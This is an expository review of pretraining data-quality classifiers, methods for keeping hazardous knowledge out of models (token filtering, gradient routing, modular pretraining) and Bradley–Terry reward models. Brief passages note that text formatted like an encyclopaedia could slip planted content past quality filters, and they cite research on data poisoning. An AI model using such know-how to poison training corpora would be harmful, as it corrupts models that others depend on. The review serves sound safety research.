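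Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trace this history and describe the method in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. An embedding model turns each document into a list of 384 numbers. The team then fits a logistic regression on equal numbers of documents from the trusted set and the web, which gives any document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to come from the trusted set. They score a sample of web text to find the cut-off that keeps the desired share of documents, and discard everything below it. Their trusted sets range from 2,250 school science questions to 6.3 million mathematical web pages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) use up to 100,000 trusted documents per language and the same number of random web pages, and normally keep the top 10% of French or Spanish text.

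FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, popularised the other kind of filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) describe how it works in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. Llama 3 70B graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A model with 110 million parameters, small enough to score an entire crawl but limited to reading 512 tokens at a time, then learned to reproduce the grades. The standard threshold is 3. According to Turki and colleagues, models trained on the filtered text needed only a tenth as many tokens to match models trained on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered English text.

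*From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow et al., 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for ELMOD, a German and English model with 2.7 billion parameters. Simple rules first cut 4.83 trillion words of German web text to 0.94 trillion. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, then graded 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5, and a linear regression on document embeddings learned to predict the grades. The regression gave 53% of the corpus a score of 1 or less. To choose a threshold, the team trained a separate model on 20 billion tokens for each candidate. A threshold of 1 was no better than none, 2 gave a measurable improvement, and 3 added nothing more. They chose 2, which keeps less than half of the corpus. Much of the discarded text was advertising, activity logs and index pages.

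A filter trained with a trusted set uses random web pages as its "bad" examples. Nobody judges these pages individually, and some of them are good. If a language model instead grades a sample of pages, the sample can represent the whole web because it includes both good and bad pages. However, the grades are weak labels, and the small classifier trained on them adds its own errors.

### What a trusted-set score measures

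Let $p_T(x)$ be the density of documents like $x$ in the trusted set, meaning how common they are there, and $p_W(x)$ their density on the web. The classifier trains on equal numbers from both. Among the training documents that look like $x$, the share from the trusted set is therefore

$$s(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x)+p_W(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_W(x)}.$$

An ideal classifier outputs this share. If worked examples make up 3% of the trusted set and 1% of the web, their ratio $r$ is 3 and their score $s$ is 0.75. Since $s$ rises with $r$, ranking documents by score also ranks them by density ratio. A document scores highly if documents like it are much more common in the trusted set than on the web, regardless of its quality.

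To connect the ratio with quality, let $g(x)$ be the chance that a web document like $x$ is good, and $\pi$ the share of good documents on the web. The density of good web documents is then $g(x)\,p_W(x)/\pi$. If the trusted set is a random sample of good web documents, this is also $p_T(x)$, and dividing by $p_W(x)$ gives

$$r(x)=\frac{g(x)}{\pi}.$$

In this case the score ranks documents by their chance of being good. The developers don't need to know $\pi$, because it only rescales the ratio.

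Real trusted sets come from a few convenient places. Let $e(x)$ be the chance that a good document like $x$ ends up in the trusted set. The density $p_T(x)$ is then proportional to $e(x)\,g(x)\,p_W(x)$, and so

$$r(x)\propto e(x)\,g(x).$$

If good documents are sampled at random, $e(x)$ is the same for all documents and does not affect the ranking. Suppose instead that 80% of court judgments on the web are worth learning from but only 40% of forum explanations are, and that a good forum explanation is ten times as likely as a good judgment to enter the trusted set. Up to a common factor, the products are 0.8 for judgments and 4 for forum explanations, so forum explanations rank higher although they are half as likely to be good. Without random sampling, the ranking is right only if the selection favours documents that are more likely to be good.

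Nait Saada and colleagues found a bias of this kind with OpenOrca, a trusted set of instructions and model-written answers. Its documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave short pages higher scores. Choosing similarly short web examples removed the bias, but adjusting the lengths in the trusted set did not. A better classifier would have had the same problem, since short documents are more common in OpenOrca than on the web.

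### Stricter filters and the loss on trusted text

If filtering is meant to find more text like the trusted set, a model trained on the filtered text should predict trusted text better. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, using several trusted sets and keeping different fractions of the text, but always enough to train without repetition.

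Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was the trusted set of mathematical pages, where the strictest filters did worse, perhaps because they selected text that was too specialised. For every trusted set except ARC-Easy, the loss on the trusted set first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web documents, the strictest filters produced models that predicted trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

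For example, suppose half of the trusted set is worked explanations and half is chat. Explanations make up 5% of the web and chat 25%, so their density ratios are 10 and 2, and everything else has a ratio of 0. We judge a model only by how well it predicts which kind of document comes next.

| Share of web text kept | Explanations in the kept text | Chat in the kept text | Loss on the trusted set |
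|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 25% | 2.19 |
| 30% | 17% | 83% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 6% | 83% | 17% | 0.99 |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | unlimited |

The loss is lowest when the kept text has the same mixture as the trusted set. Beyond that point, stricter filtering removes the chat, which is half of what the loss measures. A real model trained only on explanations can still predict some features of chat, so its loss rises but stays finite.

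The authors' explanation is that the trusted documents most like ordinary web text have low ratios, so a strict filter removes their counterparts from the web data. They tested this by splitting KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group, and the average over all ten was U-shaped. This is good evidence for their account of the loss. They also describe the filter as giving more weight to trusted documents that are unlike the web, but their formula supports this only for the cut-off. Among the documents above it, the weight is proportional to $1/r$, which is why explanations make up only 17% of the kept text in the second row of the table, although they are half of the trusted set.

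The explanation implies that matching the trusted set more closely could make a model worse at the test. Nait Saada and colleagues compared their filter with CRISP, which resamples web text to match the trusted set's mixture. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, CRISP gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the filter did, but also lower test accuracy. When the trusted set was ARC-Easy, matching it closely did improve accuracy on that test.

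Another of their experiments supports less than they claim. They kept the top 20% of web text according to OpenOrca, treated it as a plentiful trusted set, and trained a second classifier to tell it from the web. A model trained on the top 1% by the second classifier's score reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained on the plentiful set. They conclude that filtered text can beat high-quality text even when high-quality text isn't scarce. But the plentiful set was also filtered web text, so the experiment compares a strict filter with a lenient one. It's also odd that the second classifier helped at all. Every document in the top 20% is five times as common there as on the web, so an ideal classifier would give them all the same score. Any ranking among them must come from the limitations of the logistic regression.

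Test results can also improve without the text being better. The high-scoring part of KnowledgePile lies closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space, and fine-tuning a larger model on that part improved ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on all of KnowledgePile did not. With OpenOrca, the benefit was mainly on MMLU, a broad academic test, and no trusted set was best on every test.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tried a definition of quality that doesn't depend on a benchmark. They call one corpus cleaner than another if training on it gives a lower loss on the dirtier corpus than training on the dirtier corpus itself. When corpora differed in their share of scrambled documents, models trained on less scrambled text mostly did better even on more scrambled text. Corpora ranked by the quality classifier did not show this pattern. They conclude that the classifier aligns training text with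 the tests that developers use, and that it is mainly useful for removing bad text.

Developers can base quality labels directly on benchmark results. In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) score a document by how well the losses of six Llama models on it predict the models' ranking. Across all 15 pairs of models, they count how often the one with the better average on 12 benchmarks also has the lower loss on the document. They scored 900,000 documents, trained a simple word-based classifier on about 200,000 from the top and 200,000 from the bottom, and used it to keep 10% of the corpus. One-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion of the selected tokens did better than those trained on 300 billion random tokens. The method also beat DCLM's classifier by more than 2 percentage points on average, while FineWeb-Edu's classifier helped mostly on exam-like tests.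 The choice of benchmarks takes the place of the trusted set, and nobody judges the documents' quality, so documents that help with abilities outside those benchmarks won't necessarily score well.

### Educational content or encyclopaedic style

A language model that grades documents avoids the sampling problem of the trusted set, but its grades may depend on the wrong features. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with two classifiers derived from Nemotron-CC, a dataset from Nvidia.

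| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents lifted over the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts documents whose original version scored 2 or lower. The paper's abstract gives 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead of 6%. These shares are large when a filter keeps only about a tenth of the text. On 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, FineWeb-Edu's classifier again scored the rewritten versions higher on average in every area. It also scored some areas higher than others, with science among the highest, so a fixed threshold changes the mix of subjects as well as the quality.

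Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz then examined whether the fault lay in the small classifier or in the grades it had learned from. Three master's students each rated 100 documents under the same instructions as the language model, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. This suggests that the original grades were part of the problem, but the gap may not be typical, because the sample came from documents whose classifier scores had changed most under rewriting. Uniform inflation would be harmless, since developers could raise the threshold by the same amount. Inflation distorts the ranking only if some styles gain more than others, as the rewriting test suggests they do.

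A weakness of this test is that a rewritten page may really be better training text. Gold and colleagues took German documents that scored between 1.5 and 2, just below their threshold, and had a language model rewrite them as textbook passages or blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten text did as well as models trained on documents that had originally scored at least 2 or 3. If presentation affects how much a model learns, a quality score should partly reflect it. However, the rewriting model may have added knowledge or clarity of its own, and the styles differed from those in the other study. Together, the two results show that the score responds to presentation, but not how often that response is a mistake. Training one model on the pages that crossed the threshold and another on their original versions would be a more direct test.

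An outsider could exploit this sensitivity whether or not it is useful on average. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could plant text in a training corpus by formatting it like an encyclopaedia article.

### Several labels per document, and labels from other languages

A single quality score doesn't record why a document is good or bad. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue that legal analysis and technical specifications may score low on educational value and still be useful for training, while an educational page may be full of advertising or out of date. Their models give each document 18 labels, including reasoning depth, commercial bias, writing quality, intended audience and the presence of personal data. Developers can combine the labels, for example to select documents with deep reasoning and little advertising. The models cover 57 languages, and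 the team has released labels for three billion documents.

The labels reveal differences that a single score would hide. The models rated 21.4% of a German collection of PDFs as excellently written, compared with 2.4% of a German web crawl. Even the "high" quality tier of Nemotron-CC contained pages of pure marketing. But the extra labels may share the errors of the single score, because language models supplied nearly all of the training labels. The evaluation used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, as its reference, and the largest propella-1 model scored 0.779 for agreement with it, where the maximum is 1. If both models mistake encyclopaedic style for substance, measuring their agreement will not reveal the error. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and have not yet tested whether filtering with their labels produces better models.

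The largest model needs about 10.3 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to label a million documents. At that speed, labeling the 7.75 billion web documents that the K2 team scored would take about 80,000 hours, more than the 55,000 that Gold and colleagues had for training ELMOD.

Turki and colleagues tested whether quality labels carry over from one language to another, which would help with languages that have little trusted text. They trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic documents and used it to filter French. Its ranking of French documents correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. One-billion-parameter models averaged 41.5% accuracy when trained on text filtered by the Nordic classifier, 40.9% when the French classifier was used, and 39.5% without filtering.

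The two filters are best treated as equally good, because the Nordic classifier leads by only 0.6 points and changing the random seed for the classifier's training sample could shift French results by 0.8 points. Their similar performance is evidence against the scores depending mainly on features of a particular language, but it doesn't show that the scores measure content. The trusted documents in all the languages include similar question-and-answer formats, and Turki and colleagues say they cannot rule out shared formatting as the explanation.

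A classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and other Romance languages, but not French, correlated at only 0.71 with the French one. Turki and colleagues suggest that closely related grammar interfered. But they also used a different trusted set for this classifier, with added chats, Wikipedia-derived text and synthetic instructions. Changing $p_T$ changes the density ratio, so the different trusted set alone could explain the drop.

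Changing the share of text kept had a larger effect than changing the language of the labels. With a classifier trained on many languages, keeping 15% of French text instead of 10% raised accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1%. For Arabic, which has less text, keeping 10% and repeating it ten times gave worse results than keeping 56%.

### When quality labels improve the rate of learning

A label can speed up learning by improving the constant, for instance by halving the number of samples needed for any given error. It can instead improve the rate, so that the number of samples needed falls by a larger factor as the permitted error shrinks. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) shows when each happens in simple statistical models where every sample is labeled "good" or "bad".

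In one of their examples, the samples follow a bell curve with known width and unknown mean $\mu$. A sample is good if its density under this curve exceeds a known threshold, which means that it lies within some distance $c$ of $\mu$. If a sample at $x$ is good, $\mu$ must be between $x-c$ and $x+c$, and if it is bad, $\mu$ must be outside that range. The most informative samples are the ones closest to the boundary between good and bad, and with $n$ samples the closest is typically at a distance of order $1/n$. The range of possible means therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the error of the ordinary average shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

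Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 1 and half of the samples are good. The average of 10,000 samples is typically off by about 0.01, whereas their labels confine the mean to within about 0.00016. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples with the average, but only ten times as many with the labels.

The faster rate depends on a sharp boundary. If the chance of a "good" label instead falls gradually as samples get further from the mean, no single label can exclude a value of $\mu$. Moving $\mu$ by a small amount $t$ changes the probability of each label by an amount proportional to $t$, and detecting this takes on the order of $1/t^2$ labels. The samples alone already give this rate, so gradual labels improve only the constant. The learner also has to treat sharp labels as strict constraints. Fitting a gradual model to them loses the faster rate and may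 even give the wrong value of $\mu$.

Strict constraints are fragile to labeling errors. If each label has a 1% chance of being flipped, the true mean satisfies all of 1,000 labels with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the method almost certainly excludes it. Jourdan and Flammarion argue, without a full proof, that a method which tolerates some contradictions could still achieve the $1/n$ rate. Random flips at a fixed rate below one half shrink the jump at the boundary but don't remove it, so a gradual boundary is a more basic obstacle to that rate than random errors.

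An unknown threshold is easier to handle. The learner can pair every good sample with every bad one, and the resulting comparisons hold wherever the threshold lies. These comparisons preserve the faster rate for normal distributions, but for exponential distributions they carry no information about the unknown parameter, even though the original labels give the faster rate when the threshold is known.

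Grades for web documents probably belong to the gradual case, because a page that barely deserves a 3 is hard to tell from one that barely misses it, and a language model's grades for them may depend on wording or layout. In the theory, labels help to estimate the distribution that produced all the samples, including the bad ones. A quality filter discards the bad documents, which changes the distribution the language model learns. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect filtering to improve the rate, though it doesn't rule this out. Shum and colleagues measured their tenfold saving for one model size and one amount of text, so it could come from a better constant or a better rate. A saving from a better constant should stay near tenfold as the target error falls, while one from a better rate should grow.

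## Partly labelled data for keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model

Some developers also filter pre-training text to keep a model from learning things that could help someone do serious harm, such as how to make a biological weapon. The method resembles quality filtering, but mistakes matter more, because a model may learn exactly what the developers wanted to leave out from a few hazardous pages, while a few poor-quality pages barely change what it learns on average. Removing too much also does damage, because the harmless pages most easily mistaken for hazardous ones cover related subjects, such as ordinary microbiology.

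### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 2,000 documents, 950 of them hazardous. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. The model still trains on 50 hazardous documents, and the filter has removed 1,050 harmless ones. Those are only about 1% of all the harmless documents, but if they all come from the corpus's 5,000 documents on microbiology, the filter has removed 21% of the documents on that subject.

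A stricter filter misses fewer hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a hazardous-biology classifier that reached 98% recall with 44% precision and removed more than 8% of the training data.

At a fixed recall and mix of documents, the number of missed documents grows with the corpus, so a corpus 100 times larger would leave 5,000 hazardous documents in training instead of 50. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models also need fewer examples to learn something. They point to research on data poisoning, in which the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. But planted documents are written to have an effect, so ordinary documents that the filter misses may teach a model much less. So far, experiments have found filtering more effective in larger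 models.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They aimed to leave out medicine and keep related subjects, especially biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text from FineWeb-Edu.

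A document filter drops a whole page if a classifier labels it medical. A token filter leaves out only the medical words and phrases, so an article on greenhouse farming can stay even if one sentence discusses food poisoning. Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal masks the loss too, and replaces each medical token with a blank marker so the model never sees it.

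They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, the ratio of the compute used to train the filtered model to the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. In compute-optimal training, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an ordinary model with only 22 million. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the exact figure probably depends on extrapolating the trend. The gap between the two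 methods would remain large even if that estimate were considerably off.

Token filtering also did less harm to the models' performance on biology. Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds of both filters so that they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology than the document-filtered ones. Even when a mixed document is labelled correctly, a document filter either discards its harmless text or keeps its medical text. Classifier accuracy does not explain the difference, since the document classifier matched its own labels better than the token classifier did, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.94 against 0.89.

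The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They matched the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly.

This kind of filtering may make a model worse at refusing dangerous requests, because the model may need to know about a hazard to recognise them. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused medical and other questions at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so this approach gives only coarse control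 over which questions a model refuses.

### Making the token labels

Nobody had a large collection of text with every medical token marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of text. Their autoencoder was built for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature in words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. They then dropped features with unreliable descriptions, which left about 600.

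A token is labelled medical if at least two of these features activate on it four standard deviations above average. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token that activates at least one medical feature, and this repeats until no more tokens are added. For example, a label on "catheter" can spread to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Running this procedure on an entire corpus would cost too much, so the team used 8.2 million of the labelled tokens to train a small classifier. It processes the text in both directions, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" may depend on what comes after it. The training labels contain systematic errors, which the classifier may learn.

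### How wrong labels affect the filter

To test how classifier errors affect filtering, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions on the pre-training text and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The unaltered classifier already disagreed with 11% of the reference labels, and flipping one decision in ten raises this to about 19%. The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and further increases made progressively less difference.

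A learner can average out random flips in its training labels, but these flips change the filter's final decisions, so every medical token they let through goes into training. If a filter misses 1% of medical tokens, flipping a random 5% of its decisions raises that share to 5.9%. For a filter that misses 40%, the same flips raise the share only to 41%. This would explain why a little noise harms a good filter most.

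A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower its threshold, so that it removes anything that might be medical. For example, a cautious setting might remove 90% of medical tokens and 2% of the rest, and an aggressive one 99.5% and 40%. The aggressive setting leaves one-twentieth as much medical text as the cautious one but keeps 60% of everything else. With enough pre-training compute, a larger model can learn most other subjects from what remains. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that stricter filters gave a better trade-off between medical and other text as models grew, but worse performance on other text at any given size. Performance will probably suffer most in biology and other neighbouring subjects, because their tokens are the most easily mistaken for medical ones.

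Precise token labels may be unavailable for a truly hazardous subject, so Rathi and Radford also tried coarser ones. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token received the label of its document or sentence. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than those trained on precise labels. Filtering training text with either kind of classifier produced similar models, although the difference grew with model size.

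This works for much the same reason that a learner can tolerate random label flips. Suppose 20% of documents are medical. The word "the" appears in all kinds of documents, so about 20% of its labels are medical, whereas almost all labels on "catheter" are medical. Many individual labels are wrong, but the most common label for each word is right. The actual classifier also uses context, which can lead it to reproduce some of the mistakes.

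Another test used a weak classifier, built on a model with 13 million parameters, to label text for a stronger one built on a model with 224 million. The stronger token classifier became more accurate than the weak one, but the stronger document classifier was consistently worse than its weak counterpart. One likely reason is that the full training set had 8.2 million labelled tokens but only 128,000 labelled documents. Medical terms recur in many contexts, so correct labels can outweigh mistaken ones. A document has only one label, so if the weak classifier misjudges a whole type of document, there is little else in the data to correct the mistake.

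### Gradient routing

Even the best classifier will leave some hazardous text unlabelled, and the whole model learns from that text if developers rely on filtering. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different use for incomplete labels. Developers set aside a small part of the network for the hazardous knowledge, direct the training updates from labelled examples to it, and delete that part after training.

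Neural networks learn by computing a gradient, which gives the change in each parameter that would reduce the loss on an example. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example's label. Shilov and colleagues' version sorts examples into three groups.

| Label | Parts used to make the prediction | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Whole network | Removable part only |
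| No reliable label | Whole network | Whole network |
| Confidently harmless | Permanent part only | Permanent part only |

The last row trains the permanent part to work on its own. After training, the developers set every parameter in the removable part to zero.

The method helps with missing labels only if the removable part also picks up knowledge from unlabelled hazardous text. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose that it happens in three steps. First, training on labelled examples creates features in the removable part that are useful for a wider range of text. These features then help predict similar unlabelled text. Finally, the lower error on that text reduces the pressure on the permanent part to learn the same features.

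A toy model shows the last step. Let a network predict hazardous text with the sum of a removable weight $a$ and a permanent weight $b$, both starting at zero, and let the error be $1-a-b$. Each example increases the weights it can update by an amount proportional to the error. If a share $p$ of the examples has labels, all examples update $a$ but only a share $1-p$ updates $b$. When the error reaches zero, the permanent weight is

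$$b=\frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

With half of the labels missing, $b$ is one third, so deleting $a$ removes two thirds of what the network learned. A filter would have discarded the labelled half, and the single weight of a network trained on the rest would still have reached 1, given enough examples.

In practice, the removable part is much smaller than the permanent one. With 31 permanent weights for each removable weight, the toy model would leave 94% of the learning in the permanent part. Absorption in real networks therefore also requires the removable part to respond more strongly to hazardous text than the rest of the network does.

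Cloud and colleagues found signs of absorption in a 303-million-parameter model. They steered what the model learned from predicting the word "California" into a single dimension of its internal activity. The words most closely associated with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not steered.

They also trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and treated stories that mentioned forests or trees, a fifth of the data, as the knowledge to remove. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but made the model worse at other stories. A competing method, DEMix, gave the labelled forest stories a separate block of the network that was not used to predict unlabelled ones. Deleting that block removed none of the knowledge unless every forest story had a label. This supports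 the second step of the explanation, in which the removable part has to help predict unlabelled text.

### Tests with missing and imperfect labels

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The removable part of the model was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units. They withheld the labels from varying shares of the Spanish text.

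When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens with no routing. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text therefore had about the same effect on the permanent part as ordinary training on 0.7% of those tokens. The team calls this share leakage, and for a filter it is 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models, which ranged from 8 to 64 million parameters.

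These figures may be too optimistic, because deleting part of a network can make the probabilities of some words absurdly low, which exaggerates how much the model has forgotten. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main comparisons but not in the leakage measurements. In the corrected comparisons, gradient routing still removed more Spanish than filtering whenever some labels were missing, but it also made the model learn English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model ended with about the same English loss as the filtered model had after 80% of its training. If the classifier finds every hazardous example, filtering is at least as good at removal and slows learning less.

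Shilov and colleagues then looked for absorption directly. They took a model trained with complete labels, gave it new examples with no routing, and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the parameters in each part. Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the removable part than English text did, so this part responds more strongly to what it should absorb. In the permanent part, the relative updates were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish, which is hard to reconcile with the low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they did not test this.

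Their second experiment used labels with natural errors. They trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens according to Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Articles on medicine or chemistry can contain biology too, so a label for the whole article misses some of it. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

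| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient routing | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Higher numbers are better in the first column and worse in the other two. A loss of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold slowdown and 99% to a 100-fold slowdown, so the differences in the first column are larger than they look. Gradient routing removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less damage to related subjects. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because the training time freed by filtering went to more general text.

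Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method on subjects closer to the intended use. They add a small module to each layer for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialised code. Text labelled with a domain always updates that domain's module, but updates the shared core only some of the time. Developers can later switch off any module, so one training run yields versions of the model with different abilities.

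In one experiment, half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models had its labels removed. Unlabelled text updated the core and all of the modules. The baselines were filtering and FT-LoRA, which trains a core model first and then fits a small add-on for each domain. Both had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary text.

They score each method by the fraction of the baseline's training that the baseline needs to reach the same loss. On the domains to be removed, where lower is better, the modules scored 0.60 and each of the other methods scored 0.85. On ordinary text, the modules scored 0.96 and the filter 0.99. Each score is an average over three runs, and the uncertainty on the removal scores was about 0.01.

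The modules clearly beat the alternatives, but a score of 0.60 is far from complete removal, partly because a model learns a lot from other text that helps it predict virology papers, including grammar and general science. The team changed the sizes of the core and modules for this experiment because the usual design did not work well. They attribute the modules' advantage to absorption but did not test that explanation.

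### Real hazards, larger models and uneven labels

Most of these results concern medicine, Spanish or general biology, and it is unclear how well they carry over to dangerous knowledge. *DETER* (2026), which adds training that pushes a model away from unwanted text, also uses medicine as a stand-in, with models of up to about a billion parameters. It explicitly leaves open whether its trends extend to real hazards or larger models. Roland and colleagues used papers from sensitive fields, but measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. Such a task may depend on combining harmless facts, in which case labelling individual documents or tokens would not identify what to remove.

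Roland and colleagues found that, with complete labels, their method performed close to filtering up to 5 billion parameters, and that both removed more of the targeted knowledge as models grew, but they trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. The experiments with missing or wrong labels used models at least 500 times smaller than the largest K2-Horizon model. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples a filter misses. Their labels also came from models much more capable than the ones they trained, and a developer training the most capable model available would have no such annotator.

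The pattern of missing labels could matter more than their number. Rathi and Radford flipped decisions at random, and in the experiments on Spanish and on half-labelled data, the unlabelled examples resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole type of document, such as those with unusual vocabulary or in a language it handles badly. Features learned from the labelled documents might then help little in predicting the missed ones, and absorption would fail on the documents for which developers need it most.

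Two experiments come closer to this situation. Cloud and colleagues applied gradient routing to just 20 virology-related tokens in a 700-million-parameter model. Deletion and a little further training raised the loss by 0.18 on a collection of hazardous biology text and by 0.03 on ordinary web text. The increase on the biology text was still 0.17 when they left those 20 tokens out of the measurement, so the effect extended to words they had not labelled. But those words came from the same kind of text, and the comparison was with the model before deletion rather than with a model trained on filtered data.

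In the Wikipedia experiment, the missing labels also followed a pattern, because they were for biology inside articles about other subjects. However, the test of whether the model had forgotten biology used articles that the same classifier had labelled as biology. Anything the model learned from a kind of biology that the classifier never recognises would not show up in the score. A stronger test would withhold all labels from one type of hazardous document, then use labels from a separate source to measure what the model knows about that type.

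## Comparisons between answers as labels

Filters for pre-training text rely on labels for existing documents. Once a model can write answers, developers also want judgements of those answers. In RLHF, the usual label is an annotator's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Training on these choices requires a statistical model of how people choose, and that model limits what developers can learn from the labels.

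### From choices to a reward model

For each choice, the dataset records the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other answer $y_l$. In the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability of this choice is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Training looks for the reward function that makes the logarithm of this product as large as possible:

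$$\max_r\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a pre-trained language model with one that outputs a single number. Each comparison then raises the preferred answer's reward relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the reward model assigned to the opposite choice. Choices to which the model already assigned a high probability therefore change it very little.

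The formula contains only differences in reward, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. The amount can differ between prompts, so a score of 5 for a poem and 3 for a proof doesn't mean that the poem is better. When developers train the policy, they maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding $c(x)$ doesn't change which policy is best, because it changes that average by the same amount whatever the policy writes. It matters if developers want to discard all answers below a fixed score, or pass a question to a person when no answer is good enough.

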